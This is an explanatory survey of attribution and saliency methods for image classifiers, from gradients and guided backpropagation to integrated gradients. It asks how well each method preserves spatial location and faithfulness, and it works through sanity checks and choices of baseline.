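# Input attribution methods for neural networks and the preservation of spatial location

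## What an attribution map claims about location

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class it covers, such as "cat" or "toothbrush". An input attribution method takes a classifier, a picture and one of the classes, and computes a score for each pixel or region that is meant to show how much that part of the picture contributed to the class's number. The array of scores is called an attribution map. People usually view it as a heatmap on top of the picture and read it as showing where the evidence for the class was, for example around the cat's ears. That reading depends on several assumptions about the network and about how the map is computed, and some of these assumptions are false for networks in everyday use.

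A classifier computes a number for each class, called the class's logit. Classifiers usually pass their logits through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one and can serve as probabilities. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, treat the logit as the output to explain, which is the common choice. Unlike its logit, a class's probability can rise merely because another class's logit fell.

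### From pixels to a logit

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each stop, it multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map. The stride is the distance between stops. With a stride of 2, the window skips every other position, which halves the width and height of the feature map. A layer has many kernels, and each produces one feature map, or channel. A nonlinear function usually follows, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer applies its own kernels to the stack of channels. A unit is a single value at one position in one channel.

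After enough strided layers only a coarse grid remains. ResNet-50, a popular network with fifty layers, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. To get from there to a logit it uses global average pooling: it averages each feature map over all 49 positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages, with one set of weights per class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, drew a useful consequence from this arrangement. Averaging and weighting are both sums, so their order makes no difference, and the logit is equally a sum over positions:

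logit = Σₚ [ (1/49) · Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(p) ]

Here fₖ(p) is the value of channel k at position p, and wₖ is the weight of that channel for the class. Many networks also add a constant, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Each of the 49 positions therefore has a definite share in the logit, but this does not establish what in the input determines that share.

### How far a unit reaches

The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can affect it. A pixel outside the field has no effect on the unit at all, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, stress, so the field is a firm limit on where the unit's information came from. Its size follows from the kernels and strides alone. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from the last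 layer, L. Write k(l) and s(l) for the kernel width and stride of layer l, and r(l) for the number of positions in layer l, along one dimension, that feed a single unit in layer L. Then r(L) = 1 and

r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

In a stack of three layers, each with kernel width 3 and stride 2, a unit at the top depends on 2·1 + 1 = 3 positions of layer 2, which depend on 2·3 + 1 = 7 positions of layer 1, which depend on 2·7 + 1 = 15 pixels. The strides multiply, so neighbouring units at the top are 2·2·2 = 8 pixels apart. A heatmap that gives each unit its own tile of the picture will therefore use tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, but each unit depends on a region of 15 by 15 pixels, about three and a half times the area of its tile.

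The gap between the tile and the receptive field widens with depth. A fourth layer with kernel width 3 and stride 1 leaves the tile at 8 pixels but adds 2·8 = 16 pixels to the field, which is now 31 pixels wide. Deep networks contain dozens of such layers. Araujo and colleagues computed the totals for well-known networks, including the total padding. Padding is the border of zeros that designers put around a feature map so that the window also fits at the edges. These totals give the reach of the unit in the top left corner of the final grid. Its field starts outside the image, at a distance equal to the total padding, and extends from there by the width of the receptive field.

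| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing of units (pixels) | Total padding (pixels) | Columns of a 224-pixel image within the corner unit's field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 32 | 90 | 122 |
| MobileNet v1 | 315 | 32 | 126 | 189 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 239 | all 224 |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 32 | 511 | all 224 |

In ResNet-50, the receptive field of the corner unit whose tile is the top left 32 by 32 pixels extends well past the right and bottom edges of the picture, so the unit can depend on every pixel. The same calculation gives the same result for the other 48 positions, so a unit's position in the grid doesn't rule out any pixel as an influence on it.

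Padding also complicates the mapping at the edges, where part of a unit's receptive field is blank. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) points out that without padding, every unit has its own exact patch inside the image. In its example, a 224-pixel image, a 200-pixel field and a stride of 8 give (224 − 200)/8 + 1 = 4 positions along each side. The mapping is exact, but each patch covers most of the image, so knowing the patch narrows down the location very little.

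### What a unit does depend on

A pixel that can affect a unit may still have almost no effect on it. Luo and colleagues measured influence by the derivative of the unit with respect to each pixel and found it concentrated near the centre of the receptive field, because central pixels reach the unit along many more paths. In the simplest case, the layers have kernel width 2, all weights equal to one and no ReLU, so each pixel's influence is the number of paths from it to the unit. After four layers the counts are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. After sixteen layers the middle pixel has 12,870 paths and the outermost pixel has one. The profile approaches a Gaussian whose width grows with the square root of the depth, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the depth. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

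This gives some support to reading a heatmap tile by tile. But the derivation assumes linear networks and random weights, and Luo and colleagues also observed that the effective field of some networks grows during training. It is also easy to construct a network that breaks the pattern completely. A kernel of width 3 with weights 0, 0 and 1 replaces each value with that of its right-hand neighbour. Thirty such layers shift the whole picture thirty pixels to the left, so every unit depends on exactly one pixel, thirty pixels to the right of its own position. Global average pooling still gives the same logit, apart from the effect of values lost at the edge, because an average does not depend on order.

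Training on class labels does not directly require a network to keep evidence at the location it came from. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the training of segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel. Their training data contain the correct label for each pixel, while the training of a classifier corrects only the total across locations.

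How well trained classifiers preserve location in practice seems to vary with their depth. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, studied a near copy of AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow network. They replaced each 16-pixel patch of a picture with the patches whose features in the network were most similar, from a database of at least a million. Third-layer features have a receptive field 99 pixels wide, so a match could have depended on anything in that area. Yet the replacement patches showed tyres where a bicycle's tyres had been, and eyes and a nose where a cat's had been. Long and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to name the keypoint at a given spot, such as a cat's left eye. With fourth-layer features, the mean accuracy over twenty object categories was 56%, against 51% for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor of local image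 structure.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) studied deeper networks, including ResNet-101. They picked one position in the final 7-by-7 grid, altered the image in 500 small steps to push the values at that position towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed most. In a picture of a bear, the changes for some positions were concentrated in a compact part, such as the head or an ear, while for others they were spread across the body and background. In the shallowest of three face-recognition networks, the changes were mostly in the area beneath the chosen position. In the two deeper networks, positions in the top row of the grid led to changes in the middle of the face.

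The evidence shown for this is a handful of pictures, and the change that turns a unit off is a different quantity from each pixel's contribution to the unit's value. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim being tested, that a unit depends only on the pixels beneath it. It seems fair to treat the match between positions in the grid and positions in the picture as a tendency that is stronger in shallow networks and needs to be checked for each network.

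### Three questions about one heatmap

A heatmap doesn't show the resolution at which the method computed it. A smooth map on a 224×224-pixel image may hold just 49 computed numbers, one for each 32×32-pixel tile, and enlarging the map to fit the image then produces the soft outline around the object. Mucsányi and colleagues find no theoretical justification for this step and note that the choice of interpolation formula changes the result. Because ordinary interpolation only mixes neighbouring grid values, *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each value over the image as a Gaussian in the shape of the effective receptive field. This ties the enlargement to the network's structure, but it still assumes that a unit's influence is centred on its own tile.

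The value at one position in an attribution map can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, even when the map has one score per pixel. For example, each score may be the pixel's value times a coefficient that the network computed from the entire image.

An attribution map satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the logit, or to the difference between the logit and its value at a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. A score of 0.4 then represents a contribution of 0.4 logit units, whereas without completeness it may only mean that the region ranks above one with a score of 0.3. Rescaling a complete map to fill a colour range removes this property.

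In ResNet-50, the 49 shares, plus the constant if there is one, add up exactly to the logit. But the map's resolution is only 7 by 7, and each share may depend on all 50,176 pixels. Someone who checks only the sum could easily mistake an exact division of the logit for an exact division of the image.

### Explaining afterwards or by design

Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a network that has already been trained. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo et al., 2020) calls these methods passive and contrasts them with active methods, which change the architecture or training to make the network easier to interpret. A location-preserving design is an active method that aims to make the evidence shown at a position traceable to a known part of the input. Existing designs achieve this to different degrees.

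In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue that post-hoc explanations are necessarily rationalizations. Altering a network's input and watching its output can reveal internal attributions only if the network has them, and most networks have none. When features are correlated, several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. They ask instead for scores from which the network directly builds its prediction, by a simple operation on features people can interpret.

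The demand is sensible, but the distinction it makes is not quite the one between post-hoc and designed explanations. Nobody designed ResNet-50 to explain itself, but its logit is the sum of its 49 shares, so a post-hoc method can read them off without guesswork. The shares' origins in the image are unknown, however. Conversely, a network may build its prediction directly from a map whose contents look random, a risk that Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge.

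### When the map misses the object

Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a picture of a cat next to a litter box. The classifier labels the picture "cat" and the attribution map highlights the cat, but the network may have relied on the litter box. If it did, the map is wrong about the network even though it looks right. An accurate map would highlight the litter box, which would look like a failure.

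Faithfulness is how well an attribution map matches what the network used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and notes that an explanation can have either one without the other. In its example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust it without good reason, which may be worse than having an explanation nobody believes.

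A localization score measures how much of the attribution falls inside a region chosen by the evaluator, usually the object. Mucsányi and colleagues object to using it as a test of faithfulness because the comparison uses the image and its label but leaves out the network. If a classifier recognises cars by the road behind them, the method with the lower score may be more faithful. When a map highlights the background, the method may have failed, or it may have revealed that the classifier wrongly relies on the background, and the map looks the same in both cases. Gevaert and colleagues note that no perfect attribution scores exist to serve as ground truth.

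### A network of four pixels

For a small enough network one can work out the contributions by hand and compare every method with them. The four-pixel example takes the values x1, x2, x3 and x4. The first two form a left patch and the last two a right patch, and the output is

f = a + b, with a = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x3 − x4)

The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 2, 1). In the left patch, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0, so a = 1. In the right patch, 2 − 1 = 1, so b = 1 and f = 2. At the baseline, where all four pixels are zero, a = 1 − 1 = 0 and b = 0, so f = 0.

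Each term depends only on its own patch and rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x, so each patch contributes exactly 1. The term a grows with x1 + x2 until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. The sum is 2 at x, so a is saturated. Raising either pixel doesn't change a, and neither does setting one to zero while the other stays at 1. The term a falls to 0 only when both pixels are zero. The term b responds to any small change in its pixels, increasing with x3 and decreasing with x4.

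It is less clear how to divide each patch's attribution of 1 between its two pixels. In the left patch, x1 and x2 have identical roles, which supports giving each pixel half. In the right patch, giving 2 to x3 and −1 to x4 would match the subtraction inside b.

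## Saliency maps from gradients

A linear classifier needs no attribution method. If the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks. The logit S of a deep network is a complicated function of the image, but close to a given image I₀ it is nearly linear, and a first-order Taylor expansion supplies the weights:

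S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w holds one derivative for each colour value of each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network by backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the derivatives for training. Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. They called the resulting map of scores a saliency map, a name that many papers now use for attribution maps in general.

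A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. A pixel's contribution is the part of the logit that comes from the pixel having its actual value instead of its baseline value. The two differ even in a linear classifier, where a black pixel with value 0 and weight 5 has a high sensitivity but contributes nothing. The opposite happens in the four-pixel example. The left patch is saturated, so the gradient is (0, 0, 1, −1) and the patch gets a score of zero even though it supplies half of the output.

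The gradient follows the network's connections down to the pixels, so it can locate what a unit depends on even when positions in the final grid don't line up with the picture. If a network's layers shift everything by thirty pixels, for example, the gradient of a unit falls on the one pixel that the unit depends on. However, each pixel's score also depends on other pixels, because they help determine which ReLUs are active. The derivative with respect to x1 is 0 when x2 is 1, but it is 1 when x1 is 0.5 and x2 is 0.

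Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. They expected a map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a colour segmentation algorithm to draw the outline. It took the colours of the most salient 5% of pixels as typical of the object and those of the least salient 30% as typical of the background. The boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used box annotations in training. That is respectable for a network trained on class labels alone, but the boxes also depended on the segmentation, so the result is weak evidence about the precision of the raw map.

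### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value, which gives scores in logit units. In the four-pixel example, the scores are (0, 0, 2, −1). The right patch's scores correctly add up to 1, but the left patch still scores zero, so the total is 1 instead of 2.

The missing unit is the constant term. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network is exactly linear, f = w · x + c, and near this input f = x3 − x4 + 1. The scores add up to w · x and leave out c, which here is the left patch's entire contribution. In a ReLU network without biases (additive constants), c is zero and the scores are complete for a baseline of zero. A derivative of zero stays zero when multiplied by the input, so gradient times input does not fix saturation, although Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it can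 address the problem. Integrated gradients fixes saturation by averaging the gradient over images between the baseline and the input.

Gradient times input also depends on which colour the value zero stands for. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues test this by adding a constant to every input and changing the first layer's biases to cancel it. The explanation can change even though the new network gives the shifted picture the same logit that the old network gave the original.

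A shift of −2 turns the four-pixel input into (−1, −1, 0, −1). The compensated network computes a = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x1 + 2) − (x2 + 2)), while b needs no correction because the shift cancels in the difference. The gradient is still (0, 0, 1, −1), but gradient times input changes from (0, 0, 2, −1) to (0, 0, 0, 1). The score for x3 drops to zero, and x4 changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it.

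Such shifts are routine. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, where zero stands for an average value and black is negative. One defence of multiplying by the input is that it compares each pixel with zero, so a shift that changes what zero means also changes the comparison. This seems arithmetically right to me, but it means that nobody can interpret the scores without knowing the baseline, and people who multiply by the input have often chosen one without noticing.

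### Changing the rule at the ReLU

For the ordinary gradient, the backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvolution method of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal wherever it is negative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two procedures are otherwise equivalent. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, so the signal passes only where the forward input and the backward signal are both positive.

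The three methods agree on the original four-pixel input but not on two variations of it:

| Input | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| (0.25, 0.25, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

With x1 and x2 at 0.25, the left patch is no longer saturated, and raising either pixel would raise f. But a subtracts the output of its ReLU, so the backward signal at that ReLU is −1, and deconvolution and guided backpropagation set it to zero. With x3 = 1 and x4 = 2, the term b is inactive, yet deconvolution still gives its pixels nonzero scores.

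The deconvolution map is the same for all three inputs because nothing in its backward pass depends on the picture. In real networks, the picture affects the map through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood and send the backward signal to that value's position. Guided backpropagation tends to produce cleaner heatmaps than the gradient, but its scores are not derivatives of the logit.

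### Why single pixels are unreliable

Gradient maps of deep networks look speckled, with high and low scores on neighbouring pixels. Some of this speckle comes from the architecture alone. When a kernel of width 3 moves with a stride of 2, every other pixel falls in two windows and the rest fall in one. If all the weights were equal and there were no ReLUs, the gradient along a row would alternate between 2 and 1 for any image.

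ReLUs add variation that depends on the picture. Adebayo and colleagues work out the gradient for a network with one 3-by-3 kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Each pixel away from the border lies under nine windows, and each window where the ReLU is active adds one kernel weight to the pixel's derivative. In a uniform area, all nine windows are active or all nine are inactive, so neighbouring pixels get equal scores. Along an edge, the set of active windows changes from pixel to pixel. This happens even with random weights, so the map resembles the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no classifier.

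In a deep network, the derivative is a sum over very many paths, and each path contributes only if all the ReLUs along it are active. A small change to the image switches some ReLUs on or off, so the derivative can jump while the logit hardly moves. For this reason, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe the gradients of deep networks as largely decoupled from the prediction. A gradient map has a value for every pixel, but any one value may flip sign after an imperceptible change to the image. Telling whether the evidence was on the cat or the chair requires combining many of these values, and the noise may be larger than the difference between the two regions.

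*SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with the jumps by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the picture, each with random Gaussian noise added. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave sharper maps. With enough copies, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed logit, whose value for each picture is a mean of the original logit over nearby pictures.

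*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists saturation as another problem that SmoothGrad addresses. SmoothGrad helps only slightly in the four-pixel example. If pixel values range from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, then x1 + x2 falls below 1 in about 4% of the noisy copies, and the gradient for the left patch is nonzero only in those copies. The averaged gradient is roughly (0.04, 0.04, 0.96, −0.96).

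Adding noise also produces pixel values that the network never saw in training. About half of the noisy copies of a black pixel, for example, are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples. Blurring the finished map also reduces noise and takes less computation, since it needs no extra passes through the network.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

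*SmoothGrad* judged its maps largely by how coherent they looked. Adebayo and colleagues argued that appearance is a poor guide, because a method can produce a convincing picture of the object without using anything the network learned. Their test computes a map of an image for a trained network, then repeats the computation after replacing the network's weights with random values. If the two maps are alike, the method isn't sensitive to what the network learned.

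They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. For Inception, they randomized the weights in 17 cumulative steps, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by measures of visual similarity such as the structural similarity index (SSIM).

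As the network's weights were randomised step by step from the top layer down, the gradient changed substantially, but guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several steps. Their absolute scores stayed highly correlated with the original ones, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the input image, since multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of its structure visible.

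Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, among the methods that pass their tests. But its Inception maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation, so whether it passes depends on the measure.

In another experiment, they trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps again differed clearly from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, although the labels had nothing to do with its shape.

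### Objections to the randomization test

The debate began with an earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected to its conclusions in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* and, according to Binder and colleagues, showed that integrated gradients passes the test when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues responded by reporting both signed and unsigned correlations in *Sanity Checks*. They maintain that an analyst looking at a map from a network trained on random labels could still mistake it for a legitimate one.

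Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failed sanity checks to the choice of task. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map from a random network may highlight it, and a correct map from a trained network should too. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture consists of two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

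This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. But the evidence consists of example maps, and it doesn't resolve the worry that on ordinary photographs a random network's map would look just as convincing as a trained network's. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

Binder and colleagues go further and argue that a better score on the randomization test can mean a worse explanation. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance of the two maps. Unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score. They also compared the results with those of a second test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several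 versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules, did much better on this second test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but worse on the randomization test.

Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above them can't make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

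These are good reasons not to rank methods by the test. They don't fully answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, whose map barely changed even at the last step, when no trained layer remained. It may also matter that several of the authors helped develop LRP, although they concede that their own blurring test relies on implausible pictures. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization affects a method's maps, as Gevaert and colleagues do.

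A newer version of the test removes some of the advantage of noise. *REPEAT* (2024) uses it because the original takes a lot of computation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) defines the score as the complexity of the map from a fully random network minus that of the map from the trained network, divided by the complexity of the trained network's map. A method whose maps are equally noisy in both cases scores about zero. The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier built to score patches, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs it from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time, and reports correlations between −0.10 and 0.30.

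### Certified maps

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use noisy copies to obtain a guarantee about individual pixels. They first reduce a map to two labels, 1 for the pixels with the top K% of scores and 0 for the rest. They then compute this binary map for 100 copies of the picture, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15. If the copies show, at a confidence level of 99.9%, that a pixel gets the same label with a probability above τ = 0.75, the pixel is certified. Otherwise the method abstains. The certified label then stays the same for every change to the picture whose Euclidean length is below

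R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 · 0.67 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee covers the label that wins among noisy copies, and the original method may give the clean picture a different one. The radius is also small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture reaches it at about 0.00026 per value, a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

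When Anani and colleagues computed the maps at the input, the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. LRP and RISE, which averages over random masks, had the most. Anani and colleagues attribute the failures to a reliance on the size of the input values, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient and guided backpropagation don't multiply by the input. Fluctuating derivatives seem a more likely cause.

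All methods had more certified pixels when applied at the final layer. The certificate covers each of the 50,176 pixels, but in ResNet-18 the map is interpolated from a 7-by-7 grid and shows no finer detail than that grid. A method that always returned the same picture, regardless of the network, would have every pixel certified. The gradient and guided backpropagation similarly had the highest rates at this layer because they produced nearly constant grid patterns, which located the object no better than chance.

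The procedure needs 100 attribution maps for each picture, and Anani and colleagues limited their evaluation to 100 pictures because of the computation required. The gradient takes 100 backward passes per picture, while RISE, which they ran with 6,000 masks per map, takes 600,000 forward passes. When they raised τ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method, and they concluded that such a strict threshold needs more than 100 copies.

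## Integrated gradients

The gradient misses the left patch of the four-pixel example because it looks only at the input itself, where the patch is saturated. In a darker copy of the picture, raising x1 or x2 would still have raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient over all the pictures on a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The resulting method, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the score

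IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the network's output for the class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the images in between are darkened copies of the input. The integral is the pixel's average derivative over these images, and multiplying it by the factor in front gives the pixel's contribution. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at α = 1.

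### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the formula because it satisfies axioms they had set for attribution methods. They started from axioms because they had found that experiments on images could not separate an attribution method's errors from the network's errors or from artefacts of altering the image.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient fails this test because of saturation. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a counterexample that is a one-pixel version of the left patch.

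Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive equal scores if they give equal outputs on every input. For example, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are the same function for non-negative pixels, because both are zero whenever x1 is below 1. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP and DeepLIFT, a similar method, give the two networks different scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture. The axiom also implies that a network may shift its feature maps thirty pixels to the left without changing the attribution map, provided that it still computes the same logit.

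Completeness, the third property, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores. The kinks of the ReLU don't invalidate the proof, which only requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature receives the whole difference in output.

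In practice, a sum of the gradients at m equally spaced pictures between x′ and x replaces the integral, and each picture requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness lets users check the approximation, and they should increase m if the scores don't add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′).

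### The four-pixel example and its baseline

The line from a baseline of zero to the input (1, 1, 2, 1) passes through the points (α, α, 2α, α). The left term is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and then stays flat. The derivatives for x1 and x2 are 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each averages 0.5. In the right patch, x3 − x4 = α is positive for all α > 0, so the derivatives for x3 and x4 stay at 1 and −1. Multiplying the average derivatives by the pixel values gives (0.5, 0.5, 2, −1), which sums to 2, the full output. With m = 20, the left pixels get 0.45 each and the total is 1.9, which is 5% below the output.

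With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the baseline, the left pixels already have their final values, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for both. The scores are (0, 0, 2, −1). They also satisfy completeness, because they sum to 1 and the output rises from 1 at the new baseline to 2 at the input. The left patch now gets no credit, although neither the network nor the picture has changed. Even the baseline (1, 0, 0, 0) removes its credit, since one bright pixel is enough to saturate the patch. The scores therefore show how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the chosen baseline.

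### Black objects on a black baseline

A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, whatever its derivative. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a correctly classified killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. The network may rely heavily on the black skin, but with a black baseline the method cannot give those pixels a nonzero score. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

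Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and has an output close to zero. For object recognition, they chose a black image. They point out that a low output alone isn't enough, because a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope can also produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". In medical data, a value of zero is not always neutral. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet a baseline of zero would give it no importance.

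They compare several alternatives:

| Baseline | Construction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move each value to the farther end of its range | Still contains much information about the picture |
| Blurred picture | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Draw every value at random | Some values fall close to the picture's by chance |
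| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the picture | Some values again stay close to the picture's |
| Training images | Use real pictures as baselines and average the maps | Needs more samples before the scores add up |

Blurring helps little with the killer whale, because the middle of a large black area stays black. Averaging over many random baselines or training images removes the blind spot more thoroughly, since few of them match the picture at any given pixel. The version with training images is called expected gradients, and its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If half the baselines in the four-pixel example were (0, 0, 0, 0) and half (1, 1, 0, 0), the scores would be (0.25, 0.25, 2, −1), with a sum of 1.5. The left patch's credit depends on how many baselines already contain what the patch shows. This seems a reasonable way to define absence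 if the training set resembles the pictures of interest. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 images and measuring how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines. The blurred baseline did especially well when they also replaced the pixels by blurring, so the test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it replaces them. They don't name a best baseline, and their evidence wouldn't support naming one.

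### What a complete total says about location

Integrated gradients computes a score for every colour value of every pixel, so the attribution map has the same resolution as the image. Completeness guarantees that these scores add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, but not that each pixel gets the right share. A method that always gave the entire difference to the top left pixel would also be complete.

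Further axioms exclude such methods. One requires a score of zero for any pixel on which the output doesn't depend. Another, linearity, requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their scores. When a network's output is a sum of terms from separate patches, as in the four-pixel example, these axioms and completeness together guarantee that each patch's scores add up to the change in its own term, here 1 and 1. ResNet-50 doesn't split up in this way, because each of its 49 shares can depend on every pixel.

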